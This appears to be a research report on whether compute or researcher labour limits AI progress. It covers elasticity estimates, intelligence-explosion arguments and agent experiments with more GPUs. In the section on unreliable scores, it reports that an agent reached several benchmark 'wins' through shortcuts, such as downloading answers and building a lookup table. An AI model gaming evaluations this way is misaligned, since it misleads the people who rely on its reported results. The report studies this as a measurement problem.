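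| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-full-sized experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 makes compute and researchers complements, whereas the first estimate made them substitutes. It implies that adding compute alone could speed up research to at most about 325 times its present pace, if the two are weighted equally. The first estimate therefore depends a good deal on how one calculates the price of a GPU.

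Both models have serious problems. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have left the estimate of σ unchanged, but it moved from 2.58 to −0.10. The second model assumes a fixed ratio of one third, which makes the number of near-full-sized experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Experiment compute therefore in effect drops out of the second equation, and the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative wages at a given level of training compute. Twenty-seven observations of that kind can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which describes the findings as inconclusive in its paper.

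### Whether thinking can replace compute

Much of the interest in σ concerns the opposite case, where thinking work grows and compute stays fixed. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the algorithms again. A runaway version of this process is called a software intelligence explosion. If one is possible, a company could speed up its research enormously without buying more GPUs.

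Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for research to accelerate without limit. If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1−γ)λ must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1, which they consider fairly implausible because research by a constant number of humans would then also accelerate without limit. For example, if φ is 0.5, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the sum is 1.3 when σ is above 1, so progress explodes, but 0.9 when σ is exactly 1, so progress slows down.

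Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out the sceptics' case before arguing against it. Sceptics accept that better planning can save some experiment compute, but argue that once every experiment is as efficient as possible, progress will slow as ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI supported this view with an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that at about this elasticity, with equal weights on researchers and compute, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would speed up progress by a factor of only about six. Economists' estimates for other industries give maximum factors from 2 to about 100.

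Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Most of them cover short periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might do that in days or weeks. Factory data also show the effect of having more workers, but not of having cleverer or faster ones. Davidson also thinks the ceilings are implausibly low. A large supply of cognitive labour could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop bad runs early, and he finds it hard to believe that all this would yield less than a tenfold gain. That last argument rests on his judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could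 still accept the low ceiling.

Davidson's most interesting argument is that the number of experiments can grow even when compute is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same GPUs can train twice as many models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and their number does not grow. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-full-sized experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

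But the world total may be the wrong measure. A company that spends half as much compute on experiments as on its final run can do 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size, whether the final run costs $1 million or $100 million. If leading companies kept a similar ratio, each had as many useful experiments as before, so steady progress isn't evidence that they could have managed with fewer.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, in which case limited compute would not slow an explosion until its later stages. He defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without new hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10–40%. He calls the post "thrown together quickly", and its claim about the early stages is somewhat generous. With σ at 0.83 and equal weights, a thousand times as much thinking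 work makes research 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times when σ is 1, so limited compute would already deprive the company of two thirds of the possible speed.

### The symmetry objection

With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, the formula limits research to 5.7 times its original speed, whether thinking work is unlimited and compute is fixed or the reverse. A commenter on Davidson's post argued that history rules out such a limit. Experiment compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet began the current era of AI, while human work has grown by only three or four. If the two were such poor substitutes, compute should have stopped helping long ago.

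The formula makes this objection precise. Suppose compute and labour were in balance in 2012, and compute then grew by a factor of 100 million and labour by a factor of 10,000. With σ at 0.71, unlimited further compute would now speed up research by only about 6%. No sensible company would spend billions of dollars for so small a gain. The commenter added that if the elasticity were low, the share of companies' budgets spent on compute should have shrunk as GPUs got cheaper, but it has grown.

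If compute had instead been extremely scarce in 2012, hiring more researchers at the time would have achieved almost nothing, which also seems wrong.

Counting near-full-sized experiments instead of raw compute avoids most of the difficulty. The number of those experiments has not grown by eight orders of magnitude, because training runs have grown too. Companies also have reason to spend more on compute as GPUs get cheaper, since they need more of it just to keep the number of experiments constant. However, a company doesn't have to work at the largest possible size. It could make its final run a hundredth as large and do a hundred times as many experiments near that size. If progress at the smaller size were fast enough, better methods would soon make up for the lost scale.

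A different formula could treat compute and researchers' thinking asymmetrically. Perhaps more compute always helps, while more thinking stops helping once researchers have designed their experiments as well as anyone can. Historical data on the two inputs alone cannot distinguish this formula from one with σ near 1.

### Faster workers, more workers and the "slow corporation"

In these formulas, ten researchers and one researcher who thinks ten times as fast supply the same amount of thinking work, but in a laboratory their effects differ. Suppose a project consists of twenty experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last and takes a day of thinking and a day of computing. One researcher finishes in 40 days. Ten researchers also need about 40 days, because they can't start an experiment before the previous one has ended, though they could run other projects in the meantime.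 A researcher who thinks ten times as fast finishes in 22 days. Large teams also spend time coordinating and sometimes duplicate work.

The same applies to chips, because adding more of them shortens a run only as far as engineers can split the work across them. The exponent λ captures this loss. In the Cobb-Douglas example, a tenfold increase in compute made research 3.2 times as fast. If λ is 0.7, the same increase makes it only 2.2 times as fast.

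Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use a thought experiment to estimate the combined effect of researchers' speed, number and talent. NormalCorp is an AI company with 10 million H100 GPUs and 4,000 researchers and engineers, who have a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total compute, but only 800 staff, none better than today's median, and only a week. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. AutomatedCorp also has the same total compute, but its 200,000 staff are as good as the world's best and have 50 years, to represent AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. If NormalCorp makes progress ten times as fast as SlowCorp, he argues, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

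Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the parallel-work penalty gets worse as a company grows. They use an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 staff, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The fivefold increase in staff over the first range multiplies output by 3.1, and the fiftyfold increase over the second multiplies it by 3.2. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage would therefore have to come from speed and talent.

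The argument is aimed at people who think that slower researchers would do great harm but faster ones would do little good. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the benefits of faster thinking ran out at exactly human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland consider the reply that companies may already have balanced their spending on staff and chips, so that a shortage of either hurts more than a surplus helps. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat, but a hundred times the usual water would add little. They doubt that the present balance is special, because the compute used for experiments has already changed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

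SlowCorp may struggle for another reason, which is that today's research methods are not designed for its ratio of compute to staff. To use the same total compute in a week, it would need about 520 million H100s, or 650,000 per employee. A company that had always had few people and vast compute would have automated the choice and analysis of its experiments years ago. It might lose much less than a factor of ten, and the argument from symmetry would then predict a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp too. All the factors in the thought experiment are guesses, and because it holds total compute constant, it cannot show the effect of adding GPUs.

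### Which input could become the bottleneck

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a network of causes and ask how strongly each one affects the next, rather than choosing a formula for F. In the central loop, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The authors look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human staff or compute.

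They list five inputs that could hold back the loop: human labour, experiment compute, inference compute, training compute and data. Human labour would be the limit if AI agents remained unable to do some part of the research, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Experiment compute would be the limit if more capable AI researchers could achieve little without more runs, and inference compute would be the limit if the company could not run enough of those researchers. A shortage of training compute or data could prevent better algorithms from producing more capable models. A company can move its GPUs between the three kinds of compute, but more GPUs would not directly provide good judgement or new data.

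The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. In the model it is 1, because both have been tripling each year. The second is how much research effort rises when models become more capable. The third is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. A tenfold rise in efficiency adds about 15 points, which makes the third number 6.5. The second number must therefore exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

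The paper then compares this threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear how much AI helped programmers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. At 15% a point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

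The authors call this calculation very rough. The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own impressions of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the authors think it is probably too high. It also measures only engineers' output on their own tasks, which is just part of research effort, so the true return per point is probably lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over the period, and the authors believe the return has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

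Acceleration might also come in short spurts. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, total efficiency would only double. Progress would be rapid for a time and then stall until somebody improved the other process.

More GPUs could strengthen the loop from outside. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and so increases all three kinds of compute. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops in their theory but leave them out of the calculation, partly because they expect these loops to work more slowly.

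### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that the simpler models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. In Tadepalli's model, running more copies of an AI system does not help with a task the system cannot do, whereas in the simpler models enough first-year students could match the best researcher in the world.

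Rapid progress therefore needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. With half of all tasks automated and an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, even unlimited inference compute would make research only about six times as productive as it would be with the same people and no AI. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same inference compute over more tasks, and the total amount of AI work does not grow.

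Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of improvement, and both must exceed 1 for a software intelligence explosion. Efficiency grows about 2.5 times a year and research staff about 2.4 times. He divides the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second to get a return of 1.07 for efficiency. For capability he uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found that the horizon for a 50% success rate had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software rather than more compute. The resulting return for capability is 3.45.

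These figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He says this share is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

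The model leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot predict whether a shortage of experiments would stop the process. A company could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still have AI researchers waiting for GPUs to test their ideas.

To find out whether compute or researchers set the pace, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and measure the results. Because this would be expensive with human staff, they propose using AI agents instead. The cheapest option they mention is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

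## Experiments that give AI research agents more GPUs

Researchers used programs to search for neural network designs well before research agents existed, and the early searches took a great deal of compute. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network, the controller, to propose designs for others. The controller wrote each design as a list of choices, such as the size of the filters in each layer. Each proposed network was trained on a GPU to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and its accuracy was the reward that taught the controller to propose better designs. Zoph and Le ran 800 GPUs at once and trained 12,800 networks. The best of these misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for a similar network designed by people and 3.46% for the best human design in their comparison.

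Sources differ on how long the search took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two weeks. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days, which is probably right because Zoph and Le also worked on that paper. At 28 days, the search took about 540,000 GPU-hours, or 42 per network.

Better search methods soon made most of this compute unnecessary. Zoph and colleagues searched for a small building block instead of a whole network, then stacked copies of the best block. This took 500 faster GPUs four days, or 48,000 GPU-hours, and reduced the error to 2.4%. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, let all the candidate designs share one set of parameters, so none had to be trained from scratch. They reported an error of 2.89% using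 a thousandth of the compute of a standard search. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, then found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as the parameter-sharing method on two standard tests. Less than two years after the 2016 search, a laboratory that had used it to estimate how many GPUs it needed would have overestimated by a factor of about a thousand.

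### One, four and eight GPUs

Today's research agents can write any code instead of filling in a list of choices. One of the most detailed tests of giving them more GPUs is Meta's *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which ran an agent on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. It measured success by percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants the agent would have beaten.

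The agent consists of several workers and a coordinating program. Each worker is a language model (Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in most tests) with its own GPU. The coordinating program keeps every solution and its score. When a worker becomes free, the program usually gives it a high-scoring solution to improve or, 15% of the time, two solutions to combine. The worker writes code, runs it, reads the errors and submits a new solution. Each version of the agent had 72 hours for every competition and entered each one three times.

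| Version of the agent | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, workers do not share results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, no consistent hidden test | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| 8 GPUs, newer language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

After 24 hours, the version with four GPUs scored 14.4 points higher than the version with one, but the version with eight scored only 0.6 points higher than the one with four. After 72 hours, the four-GPU version was slightly ahead of the eight-GPU version. The standard errors are around 3.5 points. Much of that comes from some competitions being harder than others, which affected every version alike, so the comparisons are more reliable than the standard errors alone would imply. They still aren't reliable enough to show whether eight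 GPUs are better than four.

Eight GPUs also scored higher than one for the same number of GPU-hours. At 24 GPU-hours, which took eight GPUs three hours, they scored 59.9 and the single GPU scored 56.8. The gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that a single worker tends to get stuck on one line of improvement, while eight workers keep a more varied set of solutions.

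This advantage depended on the workers sharing results. In a version without sharing, each of the eight workers started from scratch after every submission, and the agent entered the best solution any of them had found, a method known as best-of-N sampling. The eight GPUs came within about two points of a single GPU's 24-hour score in only three hours, but by 72 hours they had levelled off at 65.2, barely above the single GPU's 63.5.

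The averages also hide large differences between competitions. With eight GPUs, the agent reached the top of the ranking in a plant disease competition within three hours, so more compute could not improve its ranking. In a competition on taxi fares, it scored 37.5 after three hours and 37.0 after 72. In another, on reading chemical structures from images, its score rose from 19.7 to 69.1 over the same period. More compute helps with problems like the last one, which are difficult but within the agent's ability, and a laboratory may not know in advance which problems those are.

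Each extra GPU came with an extra worker, so the test can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of more thinking. The closest test to one that does kept eight GPUs but used simpler workers, which wrote each solution in one go without running any of it first. The simpler workers were 5.5 points behind after three hours and 2.3 points behind after 72. More experiments eventually made up for much of the weaker thinking, which suggests that experiments and thinking can partly replace each other.

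A better agent can also raise scores, as extra GPUs do. FM-Agent 2.0, which used the same language model as Meta's agent, scored 69.6 after 24 hours on a single GPU. Meta's agent scored 56.8 with one GPU and needed several more to score higher than FM-Agent 2.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say they designed Meta's agent for large amounts of compute and that it may not be the best choice for a single GPU. Some of its gain from extra GPUs may therefore reflect how poorly it does with one.

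### Predicting the effect of more GPUs

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results with one, two, four and eight workers:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

Here P is the percentile rank, t the time in hours and N the number of workers, each with one GPU. Both logarithms grow ever more slowly, so each doubling of time or GPUs adds less to P than the last. For eight GPUs and 24 hours, the logarithms are 1.81 and 1.60, which makes g 2.81 and P 73.8. This calculation takes the logarithms as base 10, because natural logarithms would give a P of 88 for one GPU after 24 hours, far above the measured 56.8.

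| GPUs | Formula, 24 hours | Measured, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| 8 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| 16 | 76.9 (extrapolation) | – |
| 64 | 81.4 (extrapolation) | – |

The extrapolations may be too high. The formula gives a score 1.5 points too low for four GPUs and 2.0 points too high for eight, because the measured scores flatten more sharply than its smooth curve. It also assumes that with enough compute the agent would eventually win every competition, which is doubtful given its record in some of the harder ones. In a competition on detecting toxic comments, the agent scored 8.1 after three hours with eight GPUs and 8.4 after 72 hours.

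If the formula holds, 64 GPUs with the older language model would score about 81.5 after 24 hours, which is what eight GPUs scored with the newer model. Switching to the newer model would then improve the score about as much as using eight times as many GPUs. The researchers also fitted the formula to the newer model's runs with only one and two workers, and it predicted the scores for eight workers with a typical error of 3.6 points. It predicts a score of about 69 for one GPU with the newer model after 24 hours, nearly as high as eight GPUs achieved with the older model.

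The newer model also benefited less from a longer search. On eight GPUs, its score rose by 1.6 points between 24 and 72 hours, while the older model's rose by 4.2. Scores near the top of the ranking are harder to improve, which may explain some of the difference. A model that makes better guesses may also need fewer experiments.

The formula also gives a way to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours between more GPUs and more time. The best number of GPUs grows with the square root of the budget, so a laboratory with a hundred times the budget should use ten times as many GPUs for ten times as long. With 192 GPU-hours, it should run ten GPUs for about 19 hours. With 19,200, it should run about 100 for eight days, for a predicted score of 87.6. Running 800 GPUs for one day would lower the predicted score only slightly, to 86.3. Both predictions lie far outside the range of the experiments.

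### Unreliable scores

The earlier agents that Meta's researchers set out to improve chose which data to hold back for testing and reported their own scores. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let their agent do this with eight GPUs, it scored 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. In every other version, the coordinating program tested all solutions on the same hidden data and gave the workers only the score. With that test, the agent also scored 56.8 after 24 hours on a single GPU, so unreliable scoring had cancelled out the benefit of the other seven.

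The loss is so large because the agent not only picks a solution that scored well by luck or mistake at the end, but also builds new solutions on such solutions along the way.

One of these errors came from a competition in which the agent had to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer. The agent's code stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to look for numbers. The function couldn't match the two, so it returned an error of zero, the best possible score, for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would have kept the solution as its best indefinitely, however many GPUs it had.

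Earlier researchers had noticed that agents' results got worse in long searches and blamed overfitting, where an agent tunes its solutions to the particular examples in the test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked this by choosing the final solution once with the hidden data that had guided the search and once with fresh data. The choice of data made little difference, so they attribute the earlier declines to inconsistent scoring. They expect that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

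Hidden tests do not prevent every kind of false success. The same team ran their agent on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research papers, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found data contamination or other unfair shortcuts behind five of the 11. For a set of questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the answers from a public website and built a table to look them up. A laboratory with more GPUs can produce more results like these, which someone then has to check.

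### Experiments on training language models

Kaggle competitions are quite different from the work of improving language models. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two tasks that are closer to it. The first was in pre-training, the initial and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The agent had to find a faster way to train a small 124-million-parameter language model to a set level of accuracy. The second was in post-training, which improves a model that has already learned from text. The agent had to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at mathematics within a fixed training time.

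A language model proposed ideas in batches of 50 or 80, then wrote the code to test them. After each round it received the results and divided the next batch between variations on successful ideas and new ones. Si and colleagues ran ten rounds for each task with each of three models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

| | Starting point | Best result from the search | Best human result |
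|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach the set accuracy | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics is the best from a Stanford class that had the same task as an assignment. The 2.1-minute time comes from a public contest in fast training. This comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, since they searched for the highest accuracy after 25 minutes of training, and the researchers timed only the winning solution. But the gap is more than ninefold, which is probably too large for this to explain.

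Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds of search. The other two models levelled off early, and further rounds used more compute without producing much better ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did better in mathematics, reaching 69.4% in one of the first rounds by simplifying the standard method and tuning its settings, while Claude Opus 4.5 had reached only 61.6% by the end.

As in Meta's experiment, using earlier results made the compute more effective. Si and colleagues compared three rounds of search by GPT-5 with 240 ideas that GPT-5 proposed without seeing any results, and the search did much better from its second round onwards.

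The number of ideas that could be tested depended partly on programming ability. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. A laboratory that switched from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this work would test twice as many ideas with the same GPUs.

### Why reinforcement learning did not improve the best ideas

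Si and colleagues also tried to train a language model to produce better ideas. They used Qwen3-30B, a smaller model whose parameters are public, and rewarded it according to how well each idea worked. In the pre-training task, each round tested 128 ideas at once, each on eight GPUs, for a total of 1,024 GPUs. If every run lasted its full 25 minutes, 68 rounds took about 29,000 GPU-hours, roughly eleven times as much as one of the ten-round searches.

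The average idea improved. In the mathematics task, average accuracy (counting failures as zero) rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds. But the best idea in each round did not get better over time.

The reward caused this, because an idea whose code failed scored zero, and complicated ideas failed more often. Suppose a simple idea always works and scores 50, while an ambitious one works only one time in five and scores 70 when it does. The simple idea averages 50 and the ambitious one 14, so the training favours the simple idea. A laboratory that wants one excellent result should prefer the ambitious idea, because at least one attempt in a batch of 128 would almost certainly work.

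In the first round, 51 of the model's 128 pre-training ideas were versions of two simple changes: replacing one standard way of rescaling the numbers inside the network with another, and averaging the network's parameters over several points in training. By the end, 119 of 128 were, and the model was reasoning less before each proposal. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gains.

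This result shows that a laboratory can keep over a thousand GPUs busy with experiments that are nearly all alike. Testing more designs improves the best result only if the designs differ. Reinforcement learning might still produce better ideas with a different reward.

### Sixteen GPUs overnight

Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives an agent a script that trains a small language model. The agent changes the script, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if it improves the model's text predictions. With one GPU, the agent can try about ten changes an hour. SkyPilot, which makes open-source software for running jobs on cloud GPUs, gave the agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results.

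SkyPilot reports that the agent reached the same result nine times faster with 16 GPUs than it would have with one, in eight hours instead of 72. The 72-hour figure comes from a simulation, and SkyPilot has a commercial interest in the outcome. The agent completed about 90 experiments an hour on 16 GPUs, nine times as many as on one, so SkyPilot appears to have assumed that an agent with one GPU would need about the same number of experiments. It might need fewer, because it would see each result before choosing the next test. It might also need more. SkyPilot argues that testing many combinations of settings together on 16 GPUs revealed interactions that an agent making one change at a time would have missed.

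The error measure, where lower is better, fell from 1.003 to 0.974, but most of the gain came early:

| Experiments | Main subject | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | training settings | 0.022 |
| 200–420 | width of the network | 0.004 |
| 420–560 | settings for the wider network | 0.002 |
| 560–700 | optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) | 0.001 |
| 700–910 | combinations of settings | almost none |

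The first 200 experiments, which a single GPU could have run in 20 hours, produced about three quarters of the improvement. The last 210 took 16 GPUs around two hours and produced almost no further improvement. SkyPilot concludes that further progress would need new ideas or longer training runs.

Some of the later gains may come from faster hardware rather than better designs. Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were H200s, which are faster and complete about 9% more training steps in five minutes. The same design scored about 0.005 better on an H200, a bigger difference than any gain after the first 200 experiments. The agent noticed this and began testing ideas on the H100s and confirming the best ones on the H200s. It also found that one setting sometimes improved the score on the H100s but always worsened it on the H200s. If 9% more training can reverse a ranking, five-minute tests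 are an unreliable guide to which designs will do best in training runs that last for months.

The whole experiment cost less than $300. About $9 of that paid for the language model and most of the rest for the GPUs, so in this kind of work the language model costs little compared with running the agent's experiments.

### Larger budgets in mathematics

In mathematics, an agent can do research with almost no experiments, so it uses nearly all its compute for thinking. If the agent writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program can check the proof with near certainty. Tests in mathematics therefore show how much a larger budget helps when unreliable scores are not a problem.

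Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made up of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed the hardest and most interesting. Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

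Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. The first run nominally cost about $20,000, but Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they had underestimated the model's prices. Each failed attempt in that run actually cost $545 to $572. The model also solved a third conjecture in that run for $405, but this solution did not count towards the score because its cost exceeded the limit. The first run therefore cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions, and increasing total spending about sixfold produced two more.

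Success rates across repeated attempts varied widely between conjectures. The model solved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, for as little as $47, and another in all four. It solved two others in only one of three attempts each. Epoch AI also paid for 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded. If all of these attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 1.7%, because a higher chance would have produced at least one solution at least 95% of the time. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and cost $500, a 95% chance of solving one conjecture would cost about $150,000.

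Adamczewski and Bloom rightly conclude that "spending more finds more", and point out that four of the solutions cost over $300 each. But within the range they tested, the choice of model mattered more than the budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, found no solutions with a budget of $300 per conjecture.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had by 29 October 2026 solved 17 of the 68 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve. Many of these solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI had already observed that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results. Without knowing what OpenAI spent, one can't tell how much of its success came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

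### From small experiments to frontier research

Each trial in these experiments took minutes or hours and usually ran on one GPU. The 370,000 GPU-hour training run in the European Commission's example is about 4.4 million times as large as one of autoresearch's five-minute trials. The number of GPUs in Meta's formula stands for the number of experiments that can run at the same time. If each experiment needs 1,000 GPUs, a company must go from 1,000 GPUs to 8,000 to repeat Meta's step from one to eight. A company that already runs hundreds of experiments at once is on the flatter part of the curve, where each doubling adds less.

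It is also unclear whether the winning designs would work at full size. Si and colleagues did not test theirs on larger models or other data. In the autoresearch experiment, very wide and very deep networks did badly partly because they couldn't complete enough training steps in five minutes. A different design from the one the agent found might therefore do better in a longer run.

These experiments also have clear scores, which frontier research often lacks. When an agent improves a Kaggle entry or shortens a training run, people have already chosen the goal and how to measure progress. Someone who wants a model to show better judgement must first decide how to test for it. More GPUs would run the tests faster, but they wouldn't help much with designing them. Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar point about mathematics, where finding the right question is often harder than answering it.

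The agents may also have reproduced some of their answers from their training data. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that a longer search may give a language model more chances to reproduce one. They describe most of their agent's successes on AIRS-Bench as combinations of known techniques rather than fundamental advances. Frontier research also combines known techniques, and doing this well is valuable, but it is easier than finding a new method.

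One of Meta's competitions gives a small example of how research can depend on longer runs. The agent was predicting magnetic interactions between atoms and tried training its network to predict the atoms' electric charges as well, but its score got worse. The agent then read the logs and noticed that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the network was still improving. It trained a larger network for longer. The result would have won a bronze medal, and further changes raised it to gold. If the rules had allowed only 15 minutes for each trial, the agent would have had good reason to abandon the idea.

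## The historical record: how much compute past discoveries used

People made most of the discoveries behind today's models without research agents, and their papers often list the models they trained and the chips they used. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) used these details to estimate how much compute 36 pre-training innovations took. He wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to compute.

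Barnett looked for methods that developers had used, rather than the most cited ones. He started with DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two of the strongest open models of their time, and the three earlier models they built on. He then collected the methods their developers had adopted or cited as inspiration.

For each method, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of all its experiments and the peak speed of the hardware. One example is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which nearly all language models now use as their network architecture. Barnett added up the compute for every model they trained for the paper, including those trained only to test the effect of changing or removing a part. The total was about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, all on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. At the speed in the European Commission's example, a single H100 could do the same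 work in less than a day.

Sorting Barnett's list by compute gives a very wide distribution:

| Compute for the paper's experiments | Innovations | H100 GPU-hours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | – | splitting a model's training data across many chips |
| Under 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 | under 56 | the Transformer |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 4 | 56–560 | FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer |
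| 10²¹ to 10²² | 6 | 560–5,600 | removing duplicated lines from training text |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 5 | 5,600–56,000 | training models to fill gaps in the middle of a text |
| Over 10²³ | 7 | over 56,000 | the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size and data |

The innovation that used the most compute, training a model to predict several tokens at once, took about 216,000 H100 GPU-hours. A company with 100,000 GPUs could do that in a little over two hours.

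Most of the nine innovations that used negligible compute are ways to divide training between chips. They leave the mathematical result unchanged, so engineers can test them by running a few training steps and measuring the speed. But the test requires a large cluster. One of these papers used hardware with the peak speed of about 480 H100s.

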